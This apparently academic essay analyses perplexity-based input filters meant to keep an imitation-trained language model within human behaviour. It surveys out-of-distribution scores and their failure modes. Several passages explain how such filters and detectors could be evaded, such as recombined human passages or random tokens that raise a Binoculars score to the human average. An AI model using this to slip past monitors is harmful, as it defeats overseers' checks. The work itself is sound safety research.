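An imitator that has learned the corpus perfectly will, 92 per cent of the time, continue this opening as a machine would. People write this opening too, and it appears often in the corpus, but machines wrote the continuation in nearly all of those examples. Premise 1 therefore requires the demonstrators' own text to cover the input.

Most machine-written web pages probably resemble something a person might write, and if so, the behavioural bound still holds. It is more likely to fail because of text in which a machine does something people don't, such as the log of an AI agent that works through thousands of steps without a break. Training only on pages from before 2022 would not exclude all machine-written text, because programs were already filling in templates for product listings by then.

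### Character strings and token sequences

People write characters, so the human distribution P is over character strings. The model's distribution Q is over token sequences, and many sequences spell the same string. If every piece is in the vocabulary, "cat" can be one token, "c" and "at", "ca" and "t", or three single letters. A ten-letter word could be split into tokens in up to 512 ways.

The standard tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, called its canonical tokenization, so other splits hardly ever appear in training (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). A language model still gives every token sequence some probability, including those its tokenizer would never produce (*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, 2025). People constantly write "Thanks, see you on Monday", but a non-canonical tokenization of it is a token sequence that no training document contained.

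The probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its token sequences, so a filter that scores only the canonical sequence gets it slightly wrong. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the full sum by sampling. In most cases, the two log-likelihoods differed by no more than 0.5 per cent, though the gap was larger for data with long, complex words. A difference this small hardly affects a perplexity threshold.

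The effect of non-canonical tokenization on behaviour is less certain. *Broken Tokens?* reports that models are robust to non-canonical input on standard tasks, while *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that this robustness varies by language. A developer can avoid most of the problem by accepting only characters and tokenizing them in the standard way before running the filter and the imitator. If users can submit tokens directly, the filter might pass a string while the imitator receives a token sequence unlike anything it was trained on.

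### Human pieces in a combination nobody wrote

An input that a program assembles from human writing can also belong to the human distribution in some of the four senses but not others. Suppose the program joins 500 tokens of a recipe to 500 tokens of an unrelated court judgment. Each passage averages 2.50 nats per token, and the change of subject adds 10 nats over the first few words of the judgment. This raises the total from 2,500 to 2,510 nats, the average from 2.50 to 2.51, and the perplexity from 12.2 to 12.3.

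The 10 nats are a stipulation. They make the switch about 22,000 times less probable than an ordinary continuation. If the real cost were 100 nats, the perplexity would still be only 13.5. Shorter pieces cost more in total, but not by much:

| Pieces in a 1,000-token input | Joins | Average surprisal in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,000 tokens | 0 | 2.50 | 12.2 |
| 2 of 500 tokens | 1 | 2.51 | 12.3 |
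| 5 of 200 tokens | 4 | 2.54 | 12.7 |
| 10 of 100 tokens | 9 | 2.59 | 13.3 |
| 20 of 50 tokens | 19 | 2.69 | 14.7 |

Every row falls well within the two-sided band of 3.3 to 45 from the typicality example. Testing 50-token windows doesn't expose the joins either. A window containing an entire join averages 2.7 nats instead of 2.5, which is still within the window band of about 0.4 to 4.6. Unlike repeated text, joined text has roughly the surprisal of normal human writing throughout, because nearly all of it is normal human writing.

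A program can make almost a trillion ordered pairs from a million passages, and people have written practically none of them.

A defender can reply that human writers also put old words and phrases into new orders, so a filter that rejected every new combination would reject almost everything people write. For example, a 20-token sentence that averages 2.5 nats per token has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². A corpus of ten trillion tokens could hold 500 billion such sentences, so the chance that it contains this exact one is about one in ten billion. Nearly every input from an honest user will be new in this sense, and language models handle new sentences well.

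Novelty therefore can't distinguish an ordinary new sentence from a text outside the human distribution. Coherence is a better criterion, but an imperfect one. In most documents, the first half makes the second half easier to predict because one writer had one purpose. When a recipe is joined to a judgment, the recipe gives almost no information about the judgment. But people also produce incoherent text, as when they paste an article into an email and add an unrelated question, or print a war report next to a crossword in a newspaper. A program could also write a sentence that leads smoothly from the recipe to the judgment, and the resulting text could be coherent but still outside the human distribution.

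Premise 1 depends on whether the way people respond to the parts of an input determines how they would respond to the whole. Perhaps nobody has written about a dentist whose parrot dislikes Tuesdays, but the data contain dentists, parrots and whimsical stories, and a person's next sentence would draw on all of these in familiar ways. Another input might combine a hospital's dosing protocol, a message from someone who claims to be the consultant, and the rules of a game that awards points for speed. People respond to each of these differently, and no record shows which response takes priority when all three apply, so the imitator has to resolve the conflict in a way that its training determined only indirectly.

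The boundary between these two cases is gradual and varies between networks. The recipe and the judgment are probably on the safe side, because an imitator can continue the judgment, as a person asked to continue the text might. A defender expects imitators to combine human habits in roughly the way humans do. Imitators' success with new sentences is good evidence for this when the habits agree, but much weaker evidence when they conflict. The perplexity of the hospital input doesn't show which case applies, because how much a join adds to perplexity depends on how surprising the change of subject is, not on what follows from it.

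### Text that models wrote

Model-written text often has lower perplexity than human text on the same subject. In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected human and ChatGPT answers to nearly 40,000 questions in English and Chinese. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 for the English answers and a similar Chinese model for the Chinese answers. In both languages, ChatGPT's text clustered at low perplexity, for whole answers and for single sentences, while the human text had a long tail of high values.

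Newer models have the same tendency. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), researchers had three current systems rewrite human-written personal narratives and measured the perplexity of both versions with GPT-2. The originals averaged 22.8.

| Rewritten by | Perplexity after rewriting | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.7 | −22.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 20.7 | −9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8 | −4.5% |

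A perplexity filter would rank each set of rewrites as more humanlike, on average, than what the people had written. The effect varies widely between systems and is small for Gemini.

A more extreme case comes from *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), which tested models on rewriting AI-written text to sound human. The human reference texts had a GPT-2 perplexity of 23.69. Output from two versions of BART, an older model, came close at 26.69 and 27.15, while output from Mistral-7B, a larger and newer model, scored 9.03. The paper attributes Mistral's low perplexity to excessive smoothness, but adds that more stereotyped sentence structure might partly explain it.

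Text can have low perplexity and still use a varied vocabulary. On 200 samples of human and machine text, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured average GPT-2 perplexities of 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text. The machine text was nevertheless harder to compress with an ordinary file compressor, perhaps because the models combine predictable continuations with a wider vocabulary. Kendro and Maloney (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers on six measures of vocabulary use. The models differed from people on all six, and the two newest differed most. One of these, ChatGPT-4.5, used a more diverse vocabulary than the older models. Better models therefore don't necessarily write text statistically closer to human text.

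The perplexities of human and machine text overlap a lot. In the sample of 200, they varied by about 12 in either direction for machine text and 19 for human text, which is more than the gap between the averages. Detecting AI authorship would require a better score than perplexity. Most of these studies also compute perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

An input filter would use the imitator itself, which probably widens the gap for the imitator's own text. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) had models score their own text. Text written mostly by the model often had the lowest perplexity, human text generally had a higher one, and human text edited by the model came in between. This does not necessarily conflict with the rising surprisal that Cao and colleagues measured, because they studied purely predictive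 models, whereas the low scores come largely from chatbots and other further-trained systems.

A safety filter isn't always wrong to accept machine-written text. A chatbot's thank-you email, for example, is harmless because the data cover emails like it. But machine-written text tends to get low perplexity scores, so perplexity can't show whether a human wrote an input. The low scores also give an attacker who writes prompts with a language model a slight advantage over an honest person who writes their own.

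### A context that fills with the imitator's own output

Because the filter checks only the prompt, premise 1 also has to cover the text the imitator adds. After a 100-token prompt and 900 tokens of output, nine-tenths of the context is machine-written, even if the prompt came from P. If the imitator's mistakes make further mistakes more likely, even a perfect filter would protect only the beginning of the text.

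The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that errors compound as a model generates text. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of acceptable continuations, and the errors are independent, a text of n tokens stays acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at one in 1,000, this is 37 per cent after 1,000 tokens and 0.7 per cent after 5,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that this calculation holds only if the errors are independent. A model that can look back at its own output may recover from a slip, or the slip may lead to more.

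A version of this dispute predates language models. The classic worry in imitation learning is that a learner makes one small error, reaches a situation its demonstrator never faced, and makes larger errors there. On this analysis, the loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that this isn't inevitable by proving a guarantee that doesn't depend on length, which Rohatgi and colleagues later started from. Training with the logarithmic loss fits the probability of whole sequences, so the guarantee already accounts for both an early error and everything that follows from it.

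Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the length of the tasks. The imitator's shortfall against the expert stayed the same or shrank slightly as the tasks got longer. Results for text generation mostly agreed but were less clear. The theorem assumes that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues found that a different estimator could keep the error from growing with length without such a match, but it is impractical to compute.

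Human demonstrators also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that wants to do as well as an expert but sees only a version that errs at each step with probability η. If the learner only studies records, the number it needs grows roughly as (1 − η)⁻ᴴ, where H is the length of the task. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 1,000 steps, that is a factor of about 23,000. A learner that can ask the noisy expert about situations it reaches itself avoids this exponential growth. The difficulty of learning from a noisy expert matters a lot to a developer who wants flawless mathematics, but less to the behavioural bound, because an imitator that makes typos as often as people do is still imitating them.

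Experiments with language models give the pessimists some support. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, but even the best in one comparison, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' histories to contain more or fewer mistakes. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level even with a perfect history. It fell further as the share of mistakes in the history rose, and larger models were no less susceptible to this effect.

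Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. This is encouraging for practical use, but such models usually aren't trained only to imitate text.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a series of records as it processed them. Without intervention, the model made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one number in its history to be 10 too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. With a reminder of the true count before each message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. Errors can therefore persist uncorrected even in a task where they hardly ever arise. The study tested only one small model on a simple counting task, so it doesn't establish how often this happens elsewhere.

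An imitator's errors can compound without taking it outside the behavioural bound, since a clerk who inherited a ledger with a wrong number might also count on from it. The bound is at risk when the mistakes produce text that people wouldn't write, because the training data then don't cover what comes next. For example, chess annotators rarely report the capture of a queen that is still on the board, so the imitator has few examples of how people continue from such a report. However, the imitator is trained to produce continuations that resemble its training data, whereas a user may choose a prompt for any reason. A long output could therefore lie closer to P than the prompt it started from.

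Running the filter again during generation wouldn't be enough. By Mudireddy and colleagues' theorem, long text sampled from Q is almost always typical of Q, so a test of typicality under Q would rarely interrupt it. The imitator that can ask its demonstrator for help offers firmer protection. In their work on online imitation, Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge, its probability is also bounded when the imitator is in charge, and that requests for help quickly become rarer. This result covers situations the imitator caused, but it requires a person who is available to answer.

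### Human text with high perplexity

Text within the human distribution can also have high perplexity. Guo and colleagues attribute the long tail of high perplexity in their human answers to metaphors, similes and unusual word choices, which GPT-2 predicts poorly. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses perplexity to measure how conventional a text is and links high values to human stylistic creativity. A new poem can have high perplexity throughout because the poet chose words partly to avoid the expected ones.

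A scientist who coins a term and explains an unfamiliar mechanism also has to use word combinations to which the model assigns low probability. Once the term has appeared several times, the model can predict it by copying from earlier in the paper, so a long paper may pass a perplexity filter even if its abstract alone would fail.

A model predicts every word of a rare language less well because it has seen little of that language. If a user's message in such a language averages 5 nats per token, its perplexity is 148, far above the other limits in these examples, though a speaker of the language might find every word obvious.

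Rejecting these texts doesn't violate premise 2, which restricts only what the filter accepts. The filter may even be right to reject the text in the rare language, because the imitator has seen few examples of what speakers of that language do next. The poem is harder to judge. Its vocabulary is unusual, but people's responses to poems are well documented, so high perplexity isn't reliable evidence that coverage is poor.

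These rejections can still make the system less safe. A product that rejects text from poets, scientists and speakers of small languages will attract complaints, and the simplest response is to raise the perplexity threshold. Raising it from 12 to 45 multiplies the upper bound on the number of 100-token texts that pass by (45/12)¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁷.

### An average guarantee

Even with a perfect filter that accepted only inputs drawn from P, Premise 1 would still require the imitator to behave well on each accepted input. Training guarantees this at most on average. Rohatgi and colleagues bound the imitator's error over a fixed distribution of contexts as a whole.

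An error rate of 0.1 per cent can therefore describe two different kinds of imitator. One fails once in 1,000 attempts on every input. The other never fails on 999 inputs out of 1,000 and always fails on the remaining one. If users send inputs at random from P, the two fail equally often. If someone finds the bad input and sends it repeatedly, the first still fails once in 1,000 attempts, but the second fails every time.

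The training loss barely distinguishes an imitator that is occasionally inhuman in every context from one that is almost always inhuman in a few contexts, because both add a negligible amount to KL(P‖Q), where P is the human distribution and Q is the imitator's. An imitator that puts 0.1 per cent of its probability on inhuman behaviour in every context adds about 0.001 nats. One that puts 99 per cent there in one context out of 1,000, and none elsewhere, adds ln 100 nats in that context, or about 0.0046 nats on average.

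Testing can find failures that are common among human inputs. If one input in a thousand causes a failure, a random sample of about 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such input. If only one in a billion does, the developer needs about three billion inputs for the same chance, along with some way to recognise the failure when it occurs.

The average guarantee does extend to users who differ moderately from the demonstrators. If no input is more than C times as probable among the users as under P, the failure rate is at most C times the average:

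failure rate among users ≤ C × 0.001

Users who favour certain subjects by a factor of ten could see a failure rate of up to 1 per cent. For an attacker who always sends the same 100-token text, the factor C might be 10¹⁰⁸, which would make the bound useless.

A filter changes the distribution in the same way. If it accepts a share a of human text, the failure rate among accepted human inputs can be as high as 0.001/a. A filter that accepts 99 per cent of human text leaves the guarantee almost unchanged. One that accepts only the most predictable 1 per cent could raise the failure rate to 10 per cent, if the failures fall within that 1 per cent. They might well do so if much of the low-perplexity text in the corpus is machine-written, because the imitator has learned to continue such text as a machine would. To lower the failure rate, the filter would have to reject the human inputs on which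 this imitator fails, and people may have written those as naturally as any others.

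## Scores that try to correct perplexity

A perplexity filter can reject a poem but accept fifty copies of one sentence. Researchers who study out-of-distribution detection, the problem of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data, found similar failures in images, DNA and text. Some of the scores they proposed compare the probability the model assigns to an input with an estimate of how predictable that input would be anyway. Others measure the network's internal state or compare several networks.

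Most of the experiments report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen foreign input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, foreign inputs tend to get less suspicious scores than familiar ones. AUROC measures average performance on one foreign collection, so a high value is weak evidence about inputs that someone picks to get past the filter.

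### Changes of style and changes of meaning

Arora, Huang and He (2021) showed in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* that perplexity detects some kinds of out-of-distribution text better than others. They divided the features of a text into semantic features, which help predict its label in a classification task, and background features, which don't. Restaurant reviews differ from film reviews mainly in background features, because people praise both in similar words. News stories from categories missing from the training data differ from that data in semantic features.

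They compared the perplexity of a GPT-2 model, trained further on the familiar text, with the confidence of a classifier, which is the probability it gives to its most probable label. They treated low confidence as a sign of foreign text. The table shows AUROCs for some of their tests. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second.

| Familiar text | Foreign text | Main change | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
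|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| News in five categories | News in 36 other categories | Meaning | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| MNLI | Pairs built from templates (HANS) | Background | 0.983 | 0.550 |
| MNLI | Pairs with "and true is true" added five times | Background | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| MNLI | Pairs that differ by one opposite word | Meaning | 0.045 | 0.553 |

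Perplexity did better than the classifier on 11 of the 12 ordinary pairs of collections that differed mainly in background, but the classifier did better on both pairs that differed in meaning. A safety filter needs to be better at detecting differences in meaning than in background. An unfamiliar style is often harmless, whereas the hospital prompt in the previous section used ordinary English and was risky because of what it combined.

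The last two rows show the effect of repetition. When the second sentence copies the first except for one word, GPT-2 can predict most of it. The foreign pairs scored as more familiar than ordinary ones about 95 per cent of the time. Perplexity detected the HANS templates, probably because each input contains its template only once, so GPT-2 has no earlier lines to learn the pattern from.

These models had at most 345 million parameters, but newer work also finds that perplexity tracks familiar wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that the perplexity of statements under OLMo, an open language model, correlates highly with how often their word sequences occur in its training corpus. The paper reasonably treats this as support for using perplexity to estimate how well the corpus represents a statement. This estimate doesn't help when a statement combines familiar wording in an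 unfamiliar way.

### Comparison with a background model

If background features dominate the likelihood, one remedy is to cancel them. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a second model, Q₀, to capture only the background, and scored each input by the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

LLR(x) = ln Q(x) − ln Q₀(x)

A low value suggests that the input comes from outside Q's training distribution. Q₀ has the same architecture as Q but is trained on data with added noise. For DNA, the researchers replaced letters at random, usually 10 to 20 per cent of them. This destroys the longer patterns but keeps general statistics such as the proportions of the four letters.

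The method assumes that the background and semantic parts of an input are independent, so that its probability is the product of theirs. It also assumes that both models predict the background equally well, in which case the background term cancels. Text fits the independence assumption poorly. Ren and colleagues suggest that common function words could be the background and content words the semantic part, but a writer's choice of "the" or "of" depends on the content around it.

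They tested the ratio on bacterial DNA and on images. AUROC for detecting bacteria discovered after the training data's cutoff rose from 0.626 with plain likelihood to 0.755 with the ratio. For detecting images of house numbers with a model trained on images of animals and vehicles, the case that also led to the two-sided typicality test, it rose from 0.095 to about 0.93. They didn't test the ratio on natural language. They also tuned the amount of noise on other foreign data, and a developer may not have representative examples of such data.

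An invented example shows what the ratio might do to text. Suppose ordinary human writing averages 2.5 nats per token under Q and 3.5 under Q₀, so the ratio is 1 nat per token. Q₀ also learns to copy, but if its training data had 15 per cent of tokens replaced, it can give a copied token a probability of only about 0.85, a surprisal of 0.16 nats. Q's surprisal for the same token is 0.05. For fifty copies of a 20-token sentence, the ratio per token is then

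(20 × 1 + 980 × 0.11) / 1,000 ≈ 0.13

A filter that required at least 0.5 would reject the repeated text. It would also reject the template with random tokens in its slots, because both models predict the fixed words well and the random ones badly.

The recipe joined to a court judgment would still pass, because each half has a ratio of about 1 and the join lowers the total of 1,000 nats by at most 10. Text that Q wrote would probably pass too. On human text, the average log ratio is KL(P‖Q₀) − KL(P‖Q), where the subtracted term measures Q's errors. On Q's own samples, the average is KL(Q‖Q₀), with no such term subtracted.

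Rare human text might score badly on the ratio. Ren and colleagues found that, among ordinary pictures of clothing, the ones with the lowest ratios showed rare patterns, such as striped dresses and sandals with high ropes. If the same happens with text, the ratio would filter out repetition but also give poetry low scores.

### Subtracting the compressed length

A file compressor can take the place of the background model. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues argued that likelihood fails to detect out-of-distribution images because it mostly measures simplicity. Under a model trained on photographs, images of a single colour had the highest likelihood and random noise had the lowest. When the researchers simplified noise images in steps by averaging neighbouring pixels, the images' likelihood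 rose each time. The correlation between likelihood and compressed size was stronger than −0.9.

They therefore subtract the compressed length L(x) from the surprisal, with both in bits per dimension of the image:

S(x) = −log₂ Q(x) − L(x)

An input with a higher S is more suspicious. A compressor that stores an input in L bits acts like a model that gives it probability 2^−L, so S is also a likelihood ratio with the sign reversed. The score needs no extra training, but it assumes that the compressor captures the kind of predictability that should not count and nothing else.

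The correction raised AUROC for Glow, the image model from the typicality tests, from 0.083 to 0.950 on house numbers and from 0.024 to 1.000 on single-colour images. Some harder cases barely improved, and one combination of model and compressor got worse. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) found the same bias towards simple images in a newer type of generator. Serrà and colleagues suggest that the correction could work on text with a suitable compressor, but they tested it only on images.

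For text, bits per token is a sensible unit. Suppose a compressor uses 8 bits per token for ordinary English and Q uses 3.6 (the 2.5 nats of the earlier examples). Then S is 3.6 − 8, or −4.4. Fifty copies of the 20-token sentence have a total surprisal of 129 nats, or 186 bits. A compressor that stores the sentence once and then refers back to it might use 400 bits for all 1,000 tokens, so S is (186 − 400) / 1,000, or about −0.2.

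Whether the filter rejects the repeated text depends on the threshold. One rule from Serrà and colleagues treats an input as foreign only when S is above zero, so the repeated text passes. If the developer instead sets the threshold at −3 to suit ordinary English, the filter rejects the repeated text. It also rejects a message in a rare language that averages 5 nats per token, because if the compressor still needs 8 bits, S is about −0.8.

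A compressor also misses patterns that a language model can predict. A long list of consecutive numbers contains few exact repeats, so an ordinary compressor might need 6 bits per token for it, while Q might need 0.1. S would then be −5.9, which would rate the list as more human than ordinary English. Machine-written prose could also get a lower S than human prose. In the sample of 200 texts described earlier, machine text had lower perplexity and was harder to compress, and both differences lower S.

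### Perplexity against cross-perplexity

Detectors of machine-written text have a similar problem with unusual subjects. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer has high perplexity for a detector that hasn't seen the request, even though a machine wrote it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, correct for this by using a second language model to estimate how surprising the text ought to be:

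B(x) = Σᵢ ln Q₁(xᵢ) / Σᵢ Σᵥ Q₂(v) ln Q₁(v)

Here i runs over the positions in the text and v over the vocabulary, and each probability depends on the tokens before position i. The numerator is the surprisal of the actual tokens under Q₁. The denominator is the expected surprisal, under Q₁, of tokens drawn from Q₂. The logarithm of cross-perplexity is this expected surprisal averaged over tokens. The default models are two versions of Falcon-7B, one of them trained further to follow instructions. Apart from its use of a second model, the score is close to Mudireddy and colleagues' comparison of actual and expected surprisal.

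The added assumption is that two language models resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Human text scores about 1 on average, and machine text scores lower. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901. Across news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars caught over 90 per cent of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. *SPADE* (2026) still uses it as a point of comparison, running it with pairs of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models as well as Falcon.

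A filter based on Binoculars would accept high scores, so it would let in gibberish. Random sequences of tokens averaged about 1.35, which is further from the machine range than human writing is. This would be a serious error in an input filter, although Hans and colleagues point out that it is correct for a detector of machine text, because a language model would almost never generate such a sequence.

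The filter would also reject some of the text that the training data cover best. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the eleven famous texts in the test fell on the machine side of the threshold, because language models have memorised them. Binoculars did better on less familiar human writing. It correctly classified 99.67 per cent of essays by people learning English and rarely flagged human text in languages with little web data, although it missed much of the machine text in those languages.

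A developer could add an upper limit to exclude gibberish. But the score is a ratio of two sums, so surprising tokens can offset predictable ones. Suppose a chatbot's text averages 2.0 nats per token where the second model leads us to expect 2.6, for a score of 0.77. Someone then replaces one token in 18 with a random one that has a surprisal of 13 nats. If the expected surprisal stays at 2.6, the new score is

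((17 × 2.0 + 13) / 18) / 2.6 ≈ 1.00

This matches the human average. Hans and colleagues make no claims about deliberate evasion. Even without evasion, Binoculars tests whether a human wrote the text, while premise 1 depends on coverage.

### Distance inside the network

A text's probability is only the end product of a network's computation. Before that, the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, which carries information about meaning and style. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, averaged these vectors over an input to get one vector z. They fitted a bell curve to the averages from familiar text and measured the distance from its centre:

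MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the mean and Σ describes how the coordinates vary together, so an unusual combination of ordinary values counts as far away. The formula gives the squared Mahalanobis distance. The researchers' preferred score subtracts the distance to a second bell curve fitted to general web text, so it is again a comparison with a background. Both versions assume that familiar texts form one roughly bell-shaped cloud and that the averaged vector keeps the differences that matter.

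The tests covered one model that summarises BBC articles and another that translates English into French. The perplexity in this table is measured on the model's output, given the input, so the comparison with an input filter is indirect.

| Task | Foreign input | Output perplexity | Input distance | Input distance minus background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 |
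| Summary | Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Summary | Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Translation | IT texts | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 |
| Translation | Legal texts | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 |

Every score the researchers tried failed on the legal texts. Nearly half of their distinct words also occur in the training data, the highest share of any test set. By an automatic measure of quality, the model translated the legal texts better than unseen text from its own training source. The training data evidently covered them well enough for this task, so accepting them did no harm.

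In the same experiments, low perplexity only weakly predicted good summaries. The rank correlation between low perplexity and human ratings of the summaries was 0.256 for BBC articles and 0.068 for chat dialogues. Combining perplexity with distance raised the correlation across all the collections from 0.300 to as much as 0.422, because the two scores tend to flag different bad summaries.

The advantage of Mahalanobis distance over perplexity may depend on how narrow the familiar text is. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested Pythia-160M, a small language model, with the Pile, a broad collection of text, as the familiar data. The foreign sets included tweets, clinical text and posts from the forum 4chan. Mean AUROC was 0.776 for perplexity and 0.678 for Mahalanobis distance. On the 4chan posts, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.353, which is worse than guessing.

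A single bell curve plausibly fits BBC articles but fits the full range of human writing poorly, and an imitator's training data are closer to the Pile than to BBC articles. The paper's own method pools the token vectors with attention instead of averaging them, and reached 0.867. Even so, a threshold that correctly classifies 95 per cent of one kind of text would misclassify an average of 56 per cent of the other.

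Averaging also makes recombined text hard to catch. The vectors within a given Mahalanobis distance of the centre form a solid ellipsoid, which also contains the midpoint between any two of its points. If the recipe and the judgment each pass, and joining them doesn't much change their token vectors, the combination passes too. Averaging can also hide repetition, since fifty copies of a sentence may have nearly the same average vector as one copy.

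### Disagreement within an ensemble

If developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, the networks should agree where the data settle the answer and may differ elsewhere. Disagreement is therefore a more direct sign of poor coverage than low probability. One version, from earlier work by Choi, Jang and Alemi, averages the log-likelihood over the models and subtracts its variance:

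W(x) = mean of ln Qⱼ(x) − variance of ln Qⱼ(x)

where j runs over the models and a low W is suspicious. It assumes that the networks don't make the same mistakes. In the 2019 experiments by Ren and colleagues, five models scored 0.628 on DNA, against 0.626 for a single model's likelihood. On handwritten digits against a model of clothing they scored 0.221, against 0.089. The average still contains the error common to all the models, and they apparently disagreed too little to outweigh it.

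The evidence on text comes from a substitute that takes less computation. In the 2022 study, Ren and colleagues randomly switched off parts of one network to get ten variants of its output, then averaged their perplexities. AUROC was 0.497 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, about the same as guessing, and 0.956 for chat dialogues. The method still takes ten times the computation of a single perplexity score, and an average of perplexities isn't strictly a measure of disagreement.

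*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to guard models, which check conversations for unwanted behaviour. It treats disagreement among several guards as a sign that a conversation is unlike their training data, though it claims only that the guards would "ideally" disagree in such cases. It also tests perplexity and Mahalanobis distance.

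For the repaired argument, disagreement about how an input continues matters more than disagreement about its probability. Several imitators could all assign the hospital prompt a high probability but continue it differently, which would show that the data don't determine which instruction takes priority. A developer could measure this disagreement by comparing the imitators' predicted continuations. But agreement wouldn't establish that a person would continue the prompt that way. Yan and colleagues found that all the LLaMA and OPT models they tested gave high probability to repeated random strings, so an ensemble of such models would probably agree on text that no person wrote.

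### What a perfect model would leave open

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, for continuous data such as images, even knowing the exact distribution would not determine which points are anomalous. The corrections above, by contrast, are based on the idea that a better score could fix the problem with likelihood.

Their argument starts from the principle that whether an object is an anomaly shouldn't depend on how we describe it, but its density does. Suppose a factory cuts square tiles whose sides are equally likely to have any length from 0 to 1 metre. The density of the side length is 1 everywhere. If an inspector records the area a instead, the density is 1/(2√a), which is 5 for a tile with a side of 0.1 metres and 0.56 for one with a side of 0.9 metres. A filter that requires a density of at least 1 would accept every tile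 if it used side length, but would reject every tile with a side longer than half a metre if it used area.

In general, if f converts one description x into another, the new density is the old one divided by the amount by which f stretches the space around x:

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|

Le Lan and Dinh can give points almost any densities, without losing information, by choosing where to stretch the space. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality test fails in the same way, because it uses the same densities.

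Neither proof applies to text, because a string has a probability, not a density, and its probability stays the same if we translate every string into Morse code or give each one a different number. Le Lan and Dinh say their construction doesn't apply directly to discrete data, but that similar problems arise from the choice of which inputs to count as the same.

For example, suppose people can phrase an apology in a million equivalent ways, each with a probability of 10⁻¹², while a certain legal notice has only one wording, with a probability of 10⁻⁹. The notice is 1,000 times as probable as any one wording of the apology, but all the wordings of the apology together have a probability of 10⁻⁶, which is 1,000 times that of the notice. Both comparisons are correct under P, and P doesn't determine which one a filter should use.

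Perplexity is more fragile than probability because it averages surprisal over tokens, so it also depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Two 100-token texts with total surprisals of 250 and 240 nats have perplexities of 12.2 and 11.0. Suppose another tokenizer splits the first text into 125 tokens and the second into 100, and a model using it gives each text the same probability as before. The first text's perplexity falls to 7.4 and the second's stays at 11.0, so their order reverses. Le Lan and Dinh mention tokenization as one of the arbitrary choices in modelling language.

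They find ratios of two densities more promising, because stretching the input space changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But a ratio needs a background distribution, which amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like. Using perplexity involves the same kind of guess implicitly, because ranking texts of equal length by perplexity is the same as ranking them by likelihood ratio against a source that picks every token uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Backgrounds based on noisy text or a file compressor account for repetition better, but they are still guesses, and a related theorem shows that no single test works against every alternative.

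The repaired argument gives the filter the definite purpose it lacked, which is to exclude inputs on which the imitator would leave the human behavioural bound. But which inputs those are depends on how a particular network generalises, so even perfect knowledge of P wouldn't be enough to find them.

### The scores on five kinds of text

The table assumes that a developer sets each threshold to accept most ordinary human writing, and that a Binoculars filter accepts text on the human side of its threshold. M marks a tendency that researchers measured on text, though not always to study input filters. I marks an inference from the formula, the worked examples or results on other data. "Templated" refers to the earlier template with random tokens in its slots.

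| Score | Repeated | Templated | Recombined | Model-written | Rare human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Accepts (M) | Accepts (I) | Accepts (I) | Accepts (M) | Often rejects (M) |
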